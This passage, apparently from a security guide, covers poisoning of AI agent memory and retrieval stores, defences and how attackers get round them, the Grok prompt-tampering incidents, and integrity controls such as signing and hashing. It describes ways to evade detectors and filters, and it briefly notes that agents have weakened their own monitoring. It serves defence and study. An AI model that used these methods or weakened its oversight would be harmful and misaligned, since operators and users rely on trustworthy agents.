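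Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini both date from 2024, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for a current assistant. A model may also reject a false answer to a trivia question more readily than a false returns period, because it probably saw the true trivia answer in training. An operator can get a more relevant figure by planting a few harmless false passages in a test copy of its own store.

### Who can poison an agent's memory

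Memory adds a stage to the attack. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three stages: the agent must save the attacker's meaning, retrieve it for a relevant request and act on it. The saved note does not have to match the original wording, because many memory systems summarise what they save.

An attacker who can write directly to an agent's memory can plant a note there without having to persuade the agent to write it, whether by talking to the agent or by supplying something it reads. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, examined OpenClaw and similar agents and found that their designs lack integrity checks and access control for the memory files, which are plain text on the user's machine.

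MINJA, an attack published in 2025, requires only conversation with an agent that shares one memory among all its users. The attacker, an ordinary user, asks normal-looking questions that include a false piece of reasoning, for example that one patient's records now belong under another patient's number. The agent saves its answers as examples for later use. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the false explanation, until the saved examples look ordinary. MINJA's developers reported that over 95% of attempts got the planted record into memory and that over 70% changed the answer on most of their datasets.

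Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a health records agent. With an empty memory, the attack worked 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to about 6% and 0%. They rose to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three. The study used one pair of patients and one question, and its agent compared requests letter by letter instead of by meaning, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

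MINJA can harm other people only because they share a memory with the attacker. If the retailer gives each employee a separate memory, an attacker who can only talk to the assistant can poison only their own memory. *MemPoison* (2026) develops an attack for the harder case in which the agent saves only selected parts of a conversation.

Separate memories do not stop an attacker who provides content, such as the supplier whose web page contained false bank details. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false records of successful past work through documents such as a project's README file. When the agent later received a similar task, it copied the unsafe method in those records, for example by skipping a check. A few planted records made up a large share of what an agent using GPT-4o retrieved for ordinary tasks. The attack requires the agent to run code it finds in documents,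 and an attacker who can make it do that could probably do worse than edit its memory.

Other early results also depended on assumptions that favoured the attacker. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises the Zombie Agents attack because it required the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that requires less of the attacker, who only adds text to one tool result, once. The agent, running GPT-5.6-Luna, then continues with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each in a new session. The researchers tested five memory systems, each with a simple planted text and with one that a second model had repeatedly improved for that system. They also tested agents whose memory already held about 50 earlier conversations.

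| Memory system | Later tasks where the simple text was retrieved | Later tasks affected, simple text | Later tasks affected, improved text | Later tasks affected, memory already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 21% | 44% | 5% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Letta | 65% | 15% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| Memora | 86% | 20% | 30% | 5% |

The last column comes from longer runs that mixed all four kinds of task, which alone lowers the figures somewhat. Even so, the results agree with Sunil and colleagues' finding that genuine memories crowd out planted ones. An agent is probably most exposed when its memory is new or recently cleared. A full memory may also offer little protection on a subject it has no notes about, such as a new supplier.

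A low success rate per task can add up over a run. With Memora, when the memory was already in use, the attack affected 5% of later tasks, but 45% of runs had at least one affected task. If an agent pays invoices, a single affected task may be enough to cause harm.

The differences between systems come largely from how they process text. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts before saving, and the simple text got into its memory in only 61% of runs, compared with at least 98% for the others. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had saved the planted text word for word, but its search returned short facts that left the text out. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to save and retrieve more readily were easier to exploit. They add that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning.

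Planted text can also multiply. An agent that acts on a false note may save a record of what it did, and that record then supports the note. With the improved text, in 63% of the sessions where A-MEM retrieved planted material, that material included a later copy or rewrite of the original note. Deleting the original would not have removed these later versions.

### Defences and how attackers get round them

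A store can record where each passage came from and give some sources more weight. In the sofa example, the retailer could halve the score of anything from outside its policy folder. The highest-scoring planted passage would fall from 0.91 to about 0.46, well below the policy's 0.86. Under a stricter rule, the system would answer questions about refunds using only passages from the policy folder. Either rule may exclude useful material, such as a supplier's correction to its own assembly instructions. An attacker could respond by editing a document inside the trusted folder, so the protection from source weighting depends on how well the retailer controls who can write there.

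For memory, the record must include where the information came from as well as who saved it. The agent itself saved the false bank details, so they would pass a check that accepts all of the agent's own notes.

Having a model judge whether a note looks trustworthy is a poor defense. Sunil and colleagues tested a filter that gave each proposed memory a trust score from 0 to 1. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, including 54 planted ones, and gave every accepted note a perfect score.

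Another approach is to have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers. One planted passage can no longer influence how the model reads the others. This method can also come with a guarantee, which is easiest to derive for a simple vote. Suppose that without an attack, *a* passages would support the correct answer and *b* would support the most popular wrong one. If *m* planted passages enter the top five, they push out at most *m* genuine ones. The correct answer keeps at least *a* − *m* votes and the wrong one gets at most *b* + *m*, so the correct answer is certain to win if

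a − m > b + m, or m < (a − b) / 2.

If all five genuine passages give the period as 30 days, the vote withstands two planted passages, whatever they contain. If only the policy gives the period and the other four passages omit it, *a* is 1 and the guarantee doesn't cover even one planted passage. The limit applies to planted passages that reach the prompt, however many are in the store. An attacker who can fill all five places defeats the method, and Chen and colleagues argue that AgentPoison does this.

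RobustRAG, a published defence of this kind, counts keywords across the separate answers because free-text answers rarely match word for word. Zhang and colleagues tested it and several other defences on Natural Questions against the simpler version of PoisonedRAG. The last column of this table shows accuracy under Phantom. None of Phantom's planted passages reached the prompt in the undefended system, so this column gives a rough idea of how much each defence lowers accuracy in normal use.

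| Defence | False answers | Correct answers | Correct answers under Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 99% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 60% | 27% | 96% |
| InstructRAG (the model reasons about which passages to trust) | 57% | 39% | 98% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 82% |

TrustRAG, which did best here, removes suspicious passages and then has the model compare the rest with what it learned in training. But the comparison would presumably help less with a private fact like the retailer's returns period, which the model can get only from the store.

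Dahal and Xiong tested adapted versions of both defences, RobustRAG and TrustRAG, with Llama-3-8B. When five planted passages filled the prompt on HotpotQA, 71% of answers under RobustRAG endorsed the false answer and 10% did under TrustRAG, counting only the questions on which the judge reached a verdict for both defences. They could not establish how TrustRAG affects accuracy when there is no attack, because the judge could not decide whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers were correct. Many of these answers may have been vague or evasive, which would also make them less useful.

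They also tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the similarity scores, such as one passage scoring far above the rest. The detectors were set to flag about 1% of clean questions. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, the best two caught 59 of 60 successful attacks. With five planted passages, they caught none of 96, presumably because all five scored about equally high, so none stood out. An attacker can therefore avoid these detectors by planting more passages, though that makes the attack easier to notice in other ways.

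Some operators just add a warning to the system prompt, and the evidence on whether this helps conflicts. *DisarmRAG* (2025) reports that instructions to scrutinise retrieved passages cut the average success of earlier attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%. In Dahal and Xiong's test, a similar warning raised endorsement of the false answer from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. The two tests used different models and wording, so an operator should test a warning on its own system before relying on it. *DisarmRAG* also presents an attack designed to defeat such warnings by tampering with the retriever (the part that ranks passages) to stop the model correcting itself.

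### Tracing a bad answer to its source

An investigator who has the passages behind a wrong answer can remove the suspect ones and ask again to see whether the answer changes. Dahal and Xiong did this for 90 questions on which five planted passages had produced a false answer. Removing all five got rid of the false answer in 87 cases.

Removing one passage at a time can mislead an investigator. In 91 of the 92 responses that contained the false answer, a single planted passage was enough to produce it, so removing any one of the five might change nothing. The investigator should also test each passage alone. If a planted passage works only in combination with a genuine one, removing either makes the false answer disappear, and the investigator may blame the genuine one. Dahal and Xiong tried to create such cases for 311 questions and succeeded with seven on Llama-3-8B and none on Llama-3.1-70B,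 so they seem to be rare.

Researchers are developing more precise tools. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) measures how much individual tokens influence the answer, and *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) aims to find the exact characters responsible within a passage. All of these methods need the passages as they were when the model answered. If the harness did not log them, the investigator has to repeat the search, which may return different passages if the store has changed.

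### Why a hash check is not enough

A hash works well for a system prompt that should stay the same for weeks, but less well for a retrieval store that changes often. Suppose the retailer's staff update 200 documents a day. A single hash of the whole store would change daily, so a change would not indicate tampering. Separate hashes for each document would raise 200 alarms a day, and a false edit would look the same as the other 199. A newly planted document has no earlier hash to compare with. If the store keeps hashes of passages instead, adding one sentence near the start of a long document can shift where each later passage begins and change dozens of hashes.

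Agent memory is even less stable. The systems in *MemoryDojo* update their notes after every session and may rewrite, merge or link old ones. Hashes also fail to catch planted passages as duplicates. When Zou and colleagues used them to remove identical texts, PoisonedRAG's success rate did not change, because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently.

A useful check must show whether an authorised change explains the new content. Each passage can carry a record of the document version it came from, who changed that version and who approved it. A hash can confirm that the passage matches the approved version, and a passage with no such record needs investigation. This catches someone who writes directly to the index, but not someone who uses an employee's account to edit the returns policy and gets the change approved.

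## Finding out who can write, and limiting it

Before choosing any protection, a defender needs to know who can change each item the assistant depends on. Presumably only the staff who edited Lilli's prompts were supposed to be able to change them, but if CodeWall is right, anyone on the internet could. An inventory of write access is meant to find such gaps before someone else does.

### Making the inventory

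The work has five steps:

1. Log the effective prompt for several kinds of request, including one that searches documents and one that uses a tool. Trace each part back to the file, database row or server it came from.
2. Add the items that set the agent's authority but may never appear in the prompt: permission lists, hooks, the API address, the credentials each tool uses, and the settings for logs and monitoring.
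3. Add the places where the harness would load a file if one existed. A list of existing files would have missed the override file that Codex accepts.
4. For each item, record every person and program that can write to it. Go through staff, application accounts, update channels, websites, other agents and the agent itself. Use the permissions the system really grants, which may differ from the ones in the policy document.
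5. For each writer, record whether a change needs approval, and try a harmless unapproved change in a test copy to see whether anything stops it.

Some people can write to a retrieval store indirectly. If a program copies the shared drive into the store every night, everyone who can edit the drive can write to the store with a few hours' delay. Administrators who can give themselves access also belong on the list. Somebody can always reset an administrator's password, so the list could keep growing. A practical place to stop is the system that manages staff accounts.

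Here is a shortened inventory for the furniture retailer's support assistant, with invented details:

| Item | Staff who can write | Other writers | Does a change need approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (database row) | 3 prompt editors, 2 database administrators | The web application's account | In the admin page, yes; for a direct database command, no |
| Returns policy (shared drive) | 40 service staff | None | No |
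| Vector index | Search team | The nightly indexing program; suppliers, through their brochures | No |
| Memory | None | The agent; indirectly, any email or web page it reads | No |
| Order-lookup tool | Developers, through the release process | None | Yes, code review |
| Delivery-tracking tool | None | The courier company, which runs the MCP server | No |
| Permission list and hooks | Developers | The agent, whose account can write to the folder | For a release, yes; for an edit on the server, no |
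| Refund limit (in the payment service) | Payments developers, through the release process | None | Yes, two people |

Only the order-lookup tool and the refund limit have an approval step that covers every listed writer. The admin page requires a review of edits to the system prompt, but two of the three ways to change the prompt bypass that page, which the retailer might not have realized.

The agent's write access to its own permission list deserves attention first. It lets one misled session change all the later ones, and the agent probably doesn't need it. Limiting who can edit the returns policy is harder, because some of the 40 people with access need it.

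The agent itself is easy to leave off the list of writers. *Persistence (AML.TA0006)*, part of OpenClaw's threat model, lists file permissions as the only current protection against configuration tampering and rates the remaining risk as medium because an attacker needs local access. That rating looks too low because the agent already has local access, and the worm in the AgentWorm experiments spread by getting OpenClaw agents to edit their own instruction files. OpenClaw recommends adding integrity checks and an audit log for configuration changes.

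### What Red Hat found in public repositories

In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) at the software company Red Hat looked for risky settings in published agent configurations. They found 9,295 candidate repositories on GitHub through topic labels, README files, curated lists and plugin marketplaces. They then removed duplicates, failed scans and repositories with no agent configuration, only instruction files or very little else. The remaining 3,171 repositories, scanned in September 2026, comprised 2,660 setups, which combine at least two kinds of component, and 511 collections of skills.

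Three kinds of declaration counted as security exposures. The first is an unpinned MCP package, an entry that names a program to download but not its version, so the same configuration can start different code later. The second is a broad execution grant, which lets the agent run a class of commands, such as any Python program, without asking. The third is a broad grant inside a skill, which in Claude Code lasts until the user's next message.

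| Declaration | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with that kind of component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpinned MCP package | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Broad execution grant in settings | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Broad grant in a skill | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Any of these | 409 | 15.4% | |

The last column is more useful to someone who already runs MCP servers, since a setup without MCP servers can't have an unpinned one. Nineteen of the skill collections (3.7%) contained a broad grant.

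The scanner wrongly treated permission to use `find` freely as permission to run any command. `find` searches for files, but it can also run another command on each file it finds. According to Claude Code's documentation, a rule allowing `find` doesn't automatically approve the forms that run commands or delete files. The team had written a second program to check the scanner, but it contained the same mistake and so didn't catch it. Correcting the error removed 62 findings.

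Anyone who receives a scanner report should therefore check some of its findings against the documentation for the exact version in use. In another example from Kapner and colleagues, a project setting that made Claude Code skip its permission questions stopped having any effect in version 2.1.257.

None of the 409 setups is known to be compromised. The scan found risky lines in files, and the documentation shows what those lines should do in a particular harness. Kapner and colleagues did not check whether anyone runs the configurations, whether a sandbox or company policy limits them, or whether an attacker could reach them. Broad permissions may also be deliberate, for instance on a disposable machine that holds no credentials. The scanner also flagged six repositories in which one component might leak credentials through another. One was a false match, and the other five used a key in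 the ordinary way, with the service that had issued it.

The percentages also describe only the sampled repositories. The search favoured projects that advertise their agent configurations, and companies' private setups may be better or worse.

### Ways to limit writing, and what they cost

Keeping prompts apart from application data would have helped in a case like Lilli's, where the chat messages and system prompts shared a database. If the retailer moves its prompt into the code repository and ships it with each release, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the search feature may still read messages but can't rewrite the instructions. However, an editor who could once correct a wrong sentence in a minute has to wait for the next release, and the error stays live until then. A separate database with its own editing page allows faster corrections, but it is one more system to secure and back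 up.

Making access read-only at run time takes less work. The harness needs to read the system prompt but not change it, so its database account can have read-only access to that table. A coding agent can run under an account that can't write to the agent's settings folder. Some conveniences then stop working, such as a button that saves "always allow this command" for next time. Memory can't be read-only if the agent is supposed to remember anything new, and read-only access doesn't help if an attacker takes over the account that is allowed to edit.

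Pinning sets the exact version of each package or skill, so a malicious update doesn't reach the retailer automatically. OpenClaw warns that automatic updates may install a malicious version of a skill before reviewers have finished checking it. Pinning one package doesn't pin its dependencies. That requires a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package. Pinning also delays security fixes until somebody reviews them, so a team that pins everything and never updates the pins will end up running software with known flaws. The retailer can't pin the courier's tool because it runs on the courier's server. The retailer could keep an approved copy of the tool's description and refuse to load a different one, but the courier could still change what the tool does.

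Permissions work best when software outside the model enforces them. Matsuoka argues that removing a permission can only reduce what an agent can do, provided that an independent check covers every action. The retailer's refund limit meets that condition because the payment service enforces it, but a list of permissions that the model is trusted to follow does not. Each tool needs its own check, though, and a check can use only facts available to the software, so an unusual but fair refund will have to wait for a manager. Too many such requests may lead managers to approve them without looking, and are presumably also why some developers grant broad permissions in the first place. Monitoring settings need the same protection, since agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring with no attacker involved.

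Requiring a second person's approval guards against changes by someone who is allowed to write, which the other measures miss. It can stop a dishonest employee, someone using a stolen account or an honest mistake. The reviewer has to see the exact difference between the old and new text, and the author must not be able to approve their own change. Approval slows every edit and is awkward for a team of two. It is also impractical for agent memory, which may change after every conversation, although the retailer could require approval for the few notes that concern payments. Most importantly, the harness has to reject unapproved text so that nobody can bypass the review, as somebody did with xAI's review process for Grok's prompts in May 2025.

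### The Grok incident of May 2025

One version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to people who tag it on the social network X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's account that someone made an unauthorised change to that bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic.

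For a few hours that Wednesday, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists examples, including questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's pay and a wrestling match. X users posted screenshots of the replies, and CNBC got similar ones when it tested Grok.

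Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and received an answer about South Africa. According to Newsday (2025), Golbeck reasoned that chatbot answers normally vary but these kept making nearly identical points, so somebody had probably written the response into the instructions and made it appear more often than intended. If Golbeck is right, people noticed the change because its author was careless. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

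xAI published its explanation late on Thursday. It said that the change had "circumvented" its existing review process and made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review, and set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that automated systems missed. It did not identify the person, publish the planted text or explain how the change got past review. Without the last of these, outsiders can't judge whether the new checks would have stopped it.

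It was the second such change in three months. In February, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying that an employee pushed the change thinking it would help, and that xAI reverted it once users pointed it out. In both cases, the public noticed a change that an internal control should have prevented.

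xAI began publishing prompts the same week, but the limits of this became clear in July, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Many people looked for the cause in the published prompts. xAI had recently added a line there telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and the software developer Simon Willison at first thought that this and a neighbouring line were the likely root of the problem. xAI's own explanation was different. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update to other code on 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people, and that they stayed live for 16 hours.

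Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* pointed out that those instructions had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use. xAI described this as an error, not tampering, but an attacker who could change the same code would have had the same effect, and a reader of the published prompts would have seen nothing wrong. A reviewer who approves only the prompt file would also miss such a change.

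xAI did publish some further changes that month. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety and used evidence up to 3 June, gives December 2025 as the repository's last update. It is possible that Grok's prompts didn't change in those six months, but that seems unlikely. As for the other two promises, there seems to be no public description of the extra checks. If the round-the-clock team existed by July, it did not prevent a 16-hour failure.

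The Future of Life Institute found that only two of nine companies, Anthropic and xAI, disclosed the system prompts of their deployed models. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps and logs changes to them, but leaves out the tool descriptions. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, calls Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products, so Willison may no longer count xAI's repository. Publishing a prompt also shows attackers its wording. An operator that wants to avoid this can instead let all its staff read the prompt, so that more people might notice a strange sentence.

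### Two older models of integrity

Security researchers had formal rules for limiting writes long before language models existed. Kenneth Biba, who worked at MITRE, proposed one set in the 1970s. Every program and every piece of data gets an integrity level, i. A program s may read an item o only if

i(o) ≥ i(s),

and may write to it only if

i(s) ≥ i(o).

A trustworthy program therefore never takes in less trustworthy data, and a less trustworthy program never alters more trustworthy data.

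Suppose the retailer gives web pages level 1, the agent's memory level 2 and the system prompt level 3. An agent at level 2 may write to its memory but may not read a supplier's web page, so it cannot compare suppliers. An agent at level 1 may read everything but may not save notes to its memory.

Biba also described a more flexible version, the low-water-mark policy, in which a program may read anything but then drops to the level of what it has read:

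new i(s) = min(i(s), i(o)).

This suits a language model quite well, because once hostile text is in the prompt, any later output may reflect it. In the earlier example, the agent would drop to level 1 when it opened the supplier's page and could no longer save the false bank details. It also couldn't save a true and harmless note from the same conversation, such as the employee's branch. The retailer could add a second memory at level 1 for such notes, but every session that loaded it would start at level 1 too. The second memory therefore helps only if the harness leaves it out of sessions that handle payments.

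David Clark and David Wilson published a different model in 1987, based on how businesses protect their accounts. Only approved procedures may change protected data, each user may run only certain procedures on certain data, and no one person controls a whole transaction. A procedure that takes in outside data must turn it into a valid entry or reject it.

Clark and Wilson's model suits bank details. The agent may propose a new account number, but only the payment system's own procedure can store it, after someone in finance has phoned the supplier on a number already on file. The model works poorly for free-text memory because it requires a program that can check whether the protected data is valid, as an accountant checks that the books balance. No program can check a note that a supplier is reliable. The language model also can't serve as an approved procedure, since nobody can certify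 what it will write after reading arbitrary text. So the retailer should keep facts used to move money or grant access in structured records under Clark and Wilson's rules, and treat the agent's free-text notes as untrusted.

### Controls that block every route

Some controls stop an attack however it arrives, and others stop only one way in. Matsuoka shows how to tell them apart for one severe event, in which a dormant instruction causes lasting destruction across many agents. Whatever the route, six conditions must all hold:

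C = I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U

The symbol ∧ means "and". The instruction is present (I), survives until needed (D) and meets its trigger (T). The agent has the authority to act (A), something valuable is within its reach (W), and containment and recovery fail (U). The attack must also reach many agents, in one of three ways:

- Shared release: C ∧ R_I ∧ R_T. A common model or skill spreads the instruction, and a widely sent message or document spreads the trigger.
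- Later seeding: C ∧ R_S ∧ R_T. The instruction gets into memory or settings after installation, and the trigger spreads as before.
- Agent to agent: C ∧ R_P. Infected agents pass the attack to others.

A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal blocks all three routes, and it is minimal if every member is needed. Each of the six conditions in C is a minimal cut set on its own. A defender who can't guarantee removing any of them has to remove R_P, because the agent-to-agent route needs only R_P and C. The other two routes share R_T, so removing R_T and R_P blocks all three. The alternative is to remove R_I, R_S and R_P.

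| Control | Removes | Routes still open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check outside the model | A | None |
| Valuable data kept out of the agent's reach | W | None |
| Backups that no agent can alter, with a tested recovery | U | None, though the first deletions still happen |
| Checking models and skills before installation | R_I | Later seeding, agent to agent |
| Controlling all writes to memory and settings | R_S | Shared release, agent to agent |
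| Blocking messages that carry triggers | R_T | Agent to agent |
| Blocking messages between agents | R_P | Shared release, later seeding |

"None" optimistically assumes that the control never fails, so Matsuoka's example of a well-defended fleet blocks every route in at least two places. Matsuoka also considers I, D and T hard to remove reliably, because removing them means recognising a hostile instruction from its meaning, whereas ordinary software can enforce the limits on authority, targets and recovery. The full attack is still hypothetical, and Matsuoka found no public record of one up to 5 August 2026.

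The result applies to destructive actions but not to wrong answers. An assistant with no tools can still wrongly tell an employee that the returns period is 14 days. In the retailer's inventory, that figure could come from the system prompt, the policy document, the vector index or the memory, so securing only three of them would still leave a way to insert it.

The same reasoning still helps, because all four routes end with an employee relying on the assistant's answer. If the order system calculates each return deadline from the purchase date and shows it beside the chat, the employee can see that the assistant is wrong, whichever item the attacker changed. The retailer then has to protect the order system's 30-day setting, which only a few people should need to change.

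## Detecting changes in stored prompts and configurations

Limiting who can write to a prompt or settings file still leaves some people and programs with access, and any of them may be dishonest or compromised. Defenders therefore also need to detect changes to prompts and settings. Unix administrators had a similar problem in the early 1990s, when intruders hid backdoors among thousands of system files.

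### How a hash check works

Kim and Spafford's *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (1993) describes a free tool they wrote after repeated break-ins on the internet. Tripwire records a hash of each important file while the system is in a known-good state. It later recomputes the hashes and reports every file that has changed, appeared or disappeared. An administrator investigates each difference and, if the change was legitimate, updates the baseline so that Tripwire stops reporting it. The furniture retailer can check its system prompt, instruction files and settings in the same way.

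Older tools compared each file's length, owner and date of last change, but an intruder with administrator rights can alter a file and leave all three as they were. A weak checksum isn't much better. On an ordinary workstation of the time, Kim and Spafford needed 0.42 seconds to produce a different file with the same length and 16-bit checksum as the Unix login program, and four hours to match a 32-bit checksum. Current tools mostly use SHA-256, whose 256-bit output makes such a search infeasible.

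A different hash shows that something changed, but not whether anyone approved the change or whether it does harm. If an employee corrects a spelling mistake in the retailer's prompt and an attacker shortens the returns period, both edits trigger the same alert. Each time a reviewer approves a change, the retailer can store a hash of the exact text the reviewer saw. If a new hash matches none of these, somebody bypassed the review. This check won't catch a harmful change that a reviewer approved.

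Kim and Spafford also warned that administrators miss important entries in long reports full of harmless ones. Monitoring a retrieval store that changes daily would produce such reports.

### If the attacker controls the baseline or the key

An intruder who can edit the baseline can defeat the scheme, so Kim and Spafford recommended keeping it on read-only media. If the retailer stores each prompt's hash in the same database row as the prompt, one injected command can change both the prompt and the hash. The baseline should be kept in storage that the application's account can't write to.

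A digital signature removes the need for a stored baseline. An approver's software computes the signature from the text and a private key. The harness checks it with a matching public key, which need not be secret, and refuses to load any text whose signature doesn't fit. The two methods fail in different circumstances:

| What the attacker controls | Hash compared with a baseline | Signature checked at load |
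|---|---|---|
| The item only | Reveals the change | Blocks the item |
| The item and the baseline | Misses the change | Blocks the item |
| The item and the list of trusted public keys | Reveals the change | Accepts the item, because the attacker can add a key |
| The item and the private signing key | Reveals the change, unless the baseline updates itself after each signed release | Accepts the item |
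| The item and the program that runs the check | Can miss the change | Can accept the item |

A signature also stays valid after the text goes out of date. An attacker could put back last year's prompt, which a real approver signed, and restore a refund rule that the retailer has since tightened. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) gives every signed skill a version number that can only rise, and the harness rejects an older copy once it has seen a newer one. The harness has to store the newest number where the attacker can't reset it. If the retailer wants to bring back the old text, the retailer can sign it again under a new number.

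Metere's full procedure runs before the agent reads any outside input. The harness checks that the skill's manifest (its declared properties and permissions) is well formed, that the signer is on a fixed list, that the signature matches both the manifest and the content, and that the signer is allowed to approve that kind of skill. If any check fails, the harness stops the load and logs the failure. The agent can't edit a loaded skill without a person's approval, and an approved edit produces a new skill that must be checked before the next session. Metere based the design on working software and only sketches how to evaluate it. The design assumes that the attacker has not stolen the signing key or altered the harness.

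### Signed tools and prompts

MCP gives a client no built-in way to check that a tool has not changed since the user approved it, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to the protocol. *ETDI* (2025) proposes that the provider sign each tool's description, parameters and permissions under a version number, and that every new version require fresh approval. The signed definition can include a hash of the interface to the service behind the tool. Like checking the courier's tool description against an approved copy, this would catch a rewritten description but not false delivery dates that arrive through an unchanged interface.

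*Prompt Fencing* (2025) signs separate segments of a prompt, and a gateway rejects any segment with an invalid signature before the model receives the text. *A2AS* (2025) attaches a hash to each prompt in the context and lets the operator reject and log mismatches.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, extend signing to text that the agent writes itself. When an agent derives a new instruction from an earlier one, the new instruction carries the earlier one's signature, and its permissions can only stay the same or shrink. Each update to the agent's stored context also adds a link to a chain of hashes:

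Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ result)

Here σ is the signature on the tool call that authorised the update, and ‖ joins the parts end to end. Inserting text without authorisation breaks the chain. Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack in their tests with no false alarms.

Checking the signatures and the chain would not catch the false bank details from the earlier example. The agent reads the supplier's page through one permitted tool call and saves the note through another, so every signature is valid and the chain is intact. The system would stop the note only if a policy already barred the agent from saving bank details.

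Signing also conflicts with harnesses' common practice of replacing a long conversation with a summary to save space, because the summary no longer matches the signature. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of signed requirements that agents pass to one another, accepts that the full text must go into every later prompt. It also found that using a language model instead of ordinary software as the final check on those requirements cost as much and led to about 20 percentage points more violations under attack.

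As with model weights, a signature doesn't show that the content is safe. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that it covers a hidden routine in a tool as well as the legitimate code around it. Signed files may also depend on content that the signature doesn't cover. In their analysis of skills, Li and colleagues describe a June 2026 test in which researchers at Air Security got a harmless-looking skill accepted into a public repository. The skill directed agents to a web page that the researchers controlled, where they added hostile instructions after the review. They gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Every scanner had cleared the skill, and a hash of its files would not have changed.

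The same group found that about one in eight of 142,836 published skills relied on at least one outside source of instructions. An operator can review a copy of the outside page and have the skill read that copy instead, but then has to update the copy by hand.

### When to check, and what to include

A scheduled scan of stored items is cheap and covers files that the harness rarely loads but, like a nightly backup, it misses an edit that the attacker reverses in time. A check at load closes most of that gap, though not if the harness reads the file twice:

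1. The checking program opens AGENTS.md, computes its hash and finds that it matches.
2. A malicious program replaces the file a few milliseconds later.
3. The harness opens AGENTS.md by name and loads the attacker's text.
4. The malicious program puts the original back, so the next check also passes.

If a harness checks a file and then reads it again to load it, an attacker can change the file between the two reads. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The harness can avoid it by reading the file once, hashing the bytes in memory and sending those same bytes to the model. If the harness reloads its settings during a session, it has to repeat the check.

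Agents can have the same flaw in their own work, for example when they read an account balance and act on it after it has changed. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found a possible flaw of this kind in 56 of 66 realistic agent tasks. Its combined defences reduced the share of runs with an actual flaw from 12% to only 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Configuration files are easier to protect because the harness controls both the check and the use.

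Checking the effective prompt catches the most changes, because it also covers changes to the code that assembles the prompt, like the one behind Grok's July 2025 failure. But the effective prompt differs for every request, so it can't be checked against a single hash. Suppose the retailer's template has gaps for the employee's name, the branch and the date. The harness logs the values it filled in. A separate program then inserts those values into the approved template and compares the result with the text sent to the model. Any difference points to tampering or a bug. This program should run outside the harness, for instance in a gateway, because the attacker may have changed the harness itself.

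The gaps need limits, or an attacker could put a paragraph of instructions in the branch field. The gateway can require a real date and a branch from the retailer's list. It can't restrict retrieved passages or memory notes this way because their contents aren't known in advance, so they need the records of origin described earlier.

File-monitoring tools don't work for prompts and configurations stored in database rows, because the database's own files change all the time. The checker should read the rows through its own read-only account and put the fields in a fixed order and format before hashing them, so that harmless differences in spacing don't raise alarms. The hash or signature should cover the assistant's name, the version and the "active" flag as well as the text. If it covers only the text, an attacker can move a correctly signed test prompt, perhaps one without refund limits,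 into the live assistant's row. The checker also needs a list of the rows that should exist to detect additions and deletions.

### Logs that the application can't alter

Kim and Spafford's *Monitoring File System Integrity with Tripwire* describes a scenario in which an intruder logs in to a network as the most powerful user and deletes the audit files on each machine. An attacker could do the same through an application that can edit its own audit log, so the database should send each entry to another system as soon as it is written, using an account that can add entries but not change them.

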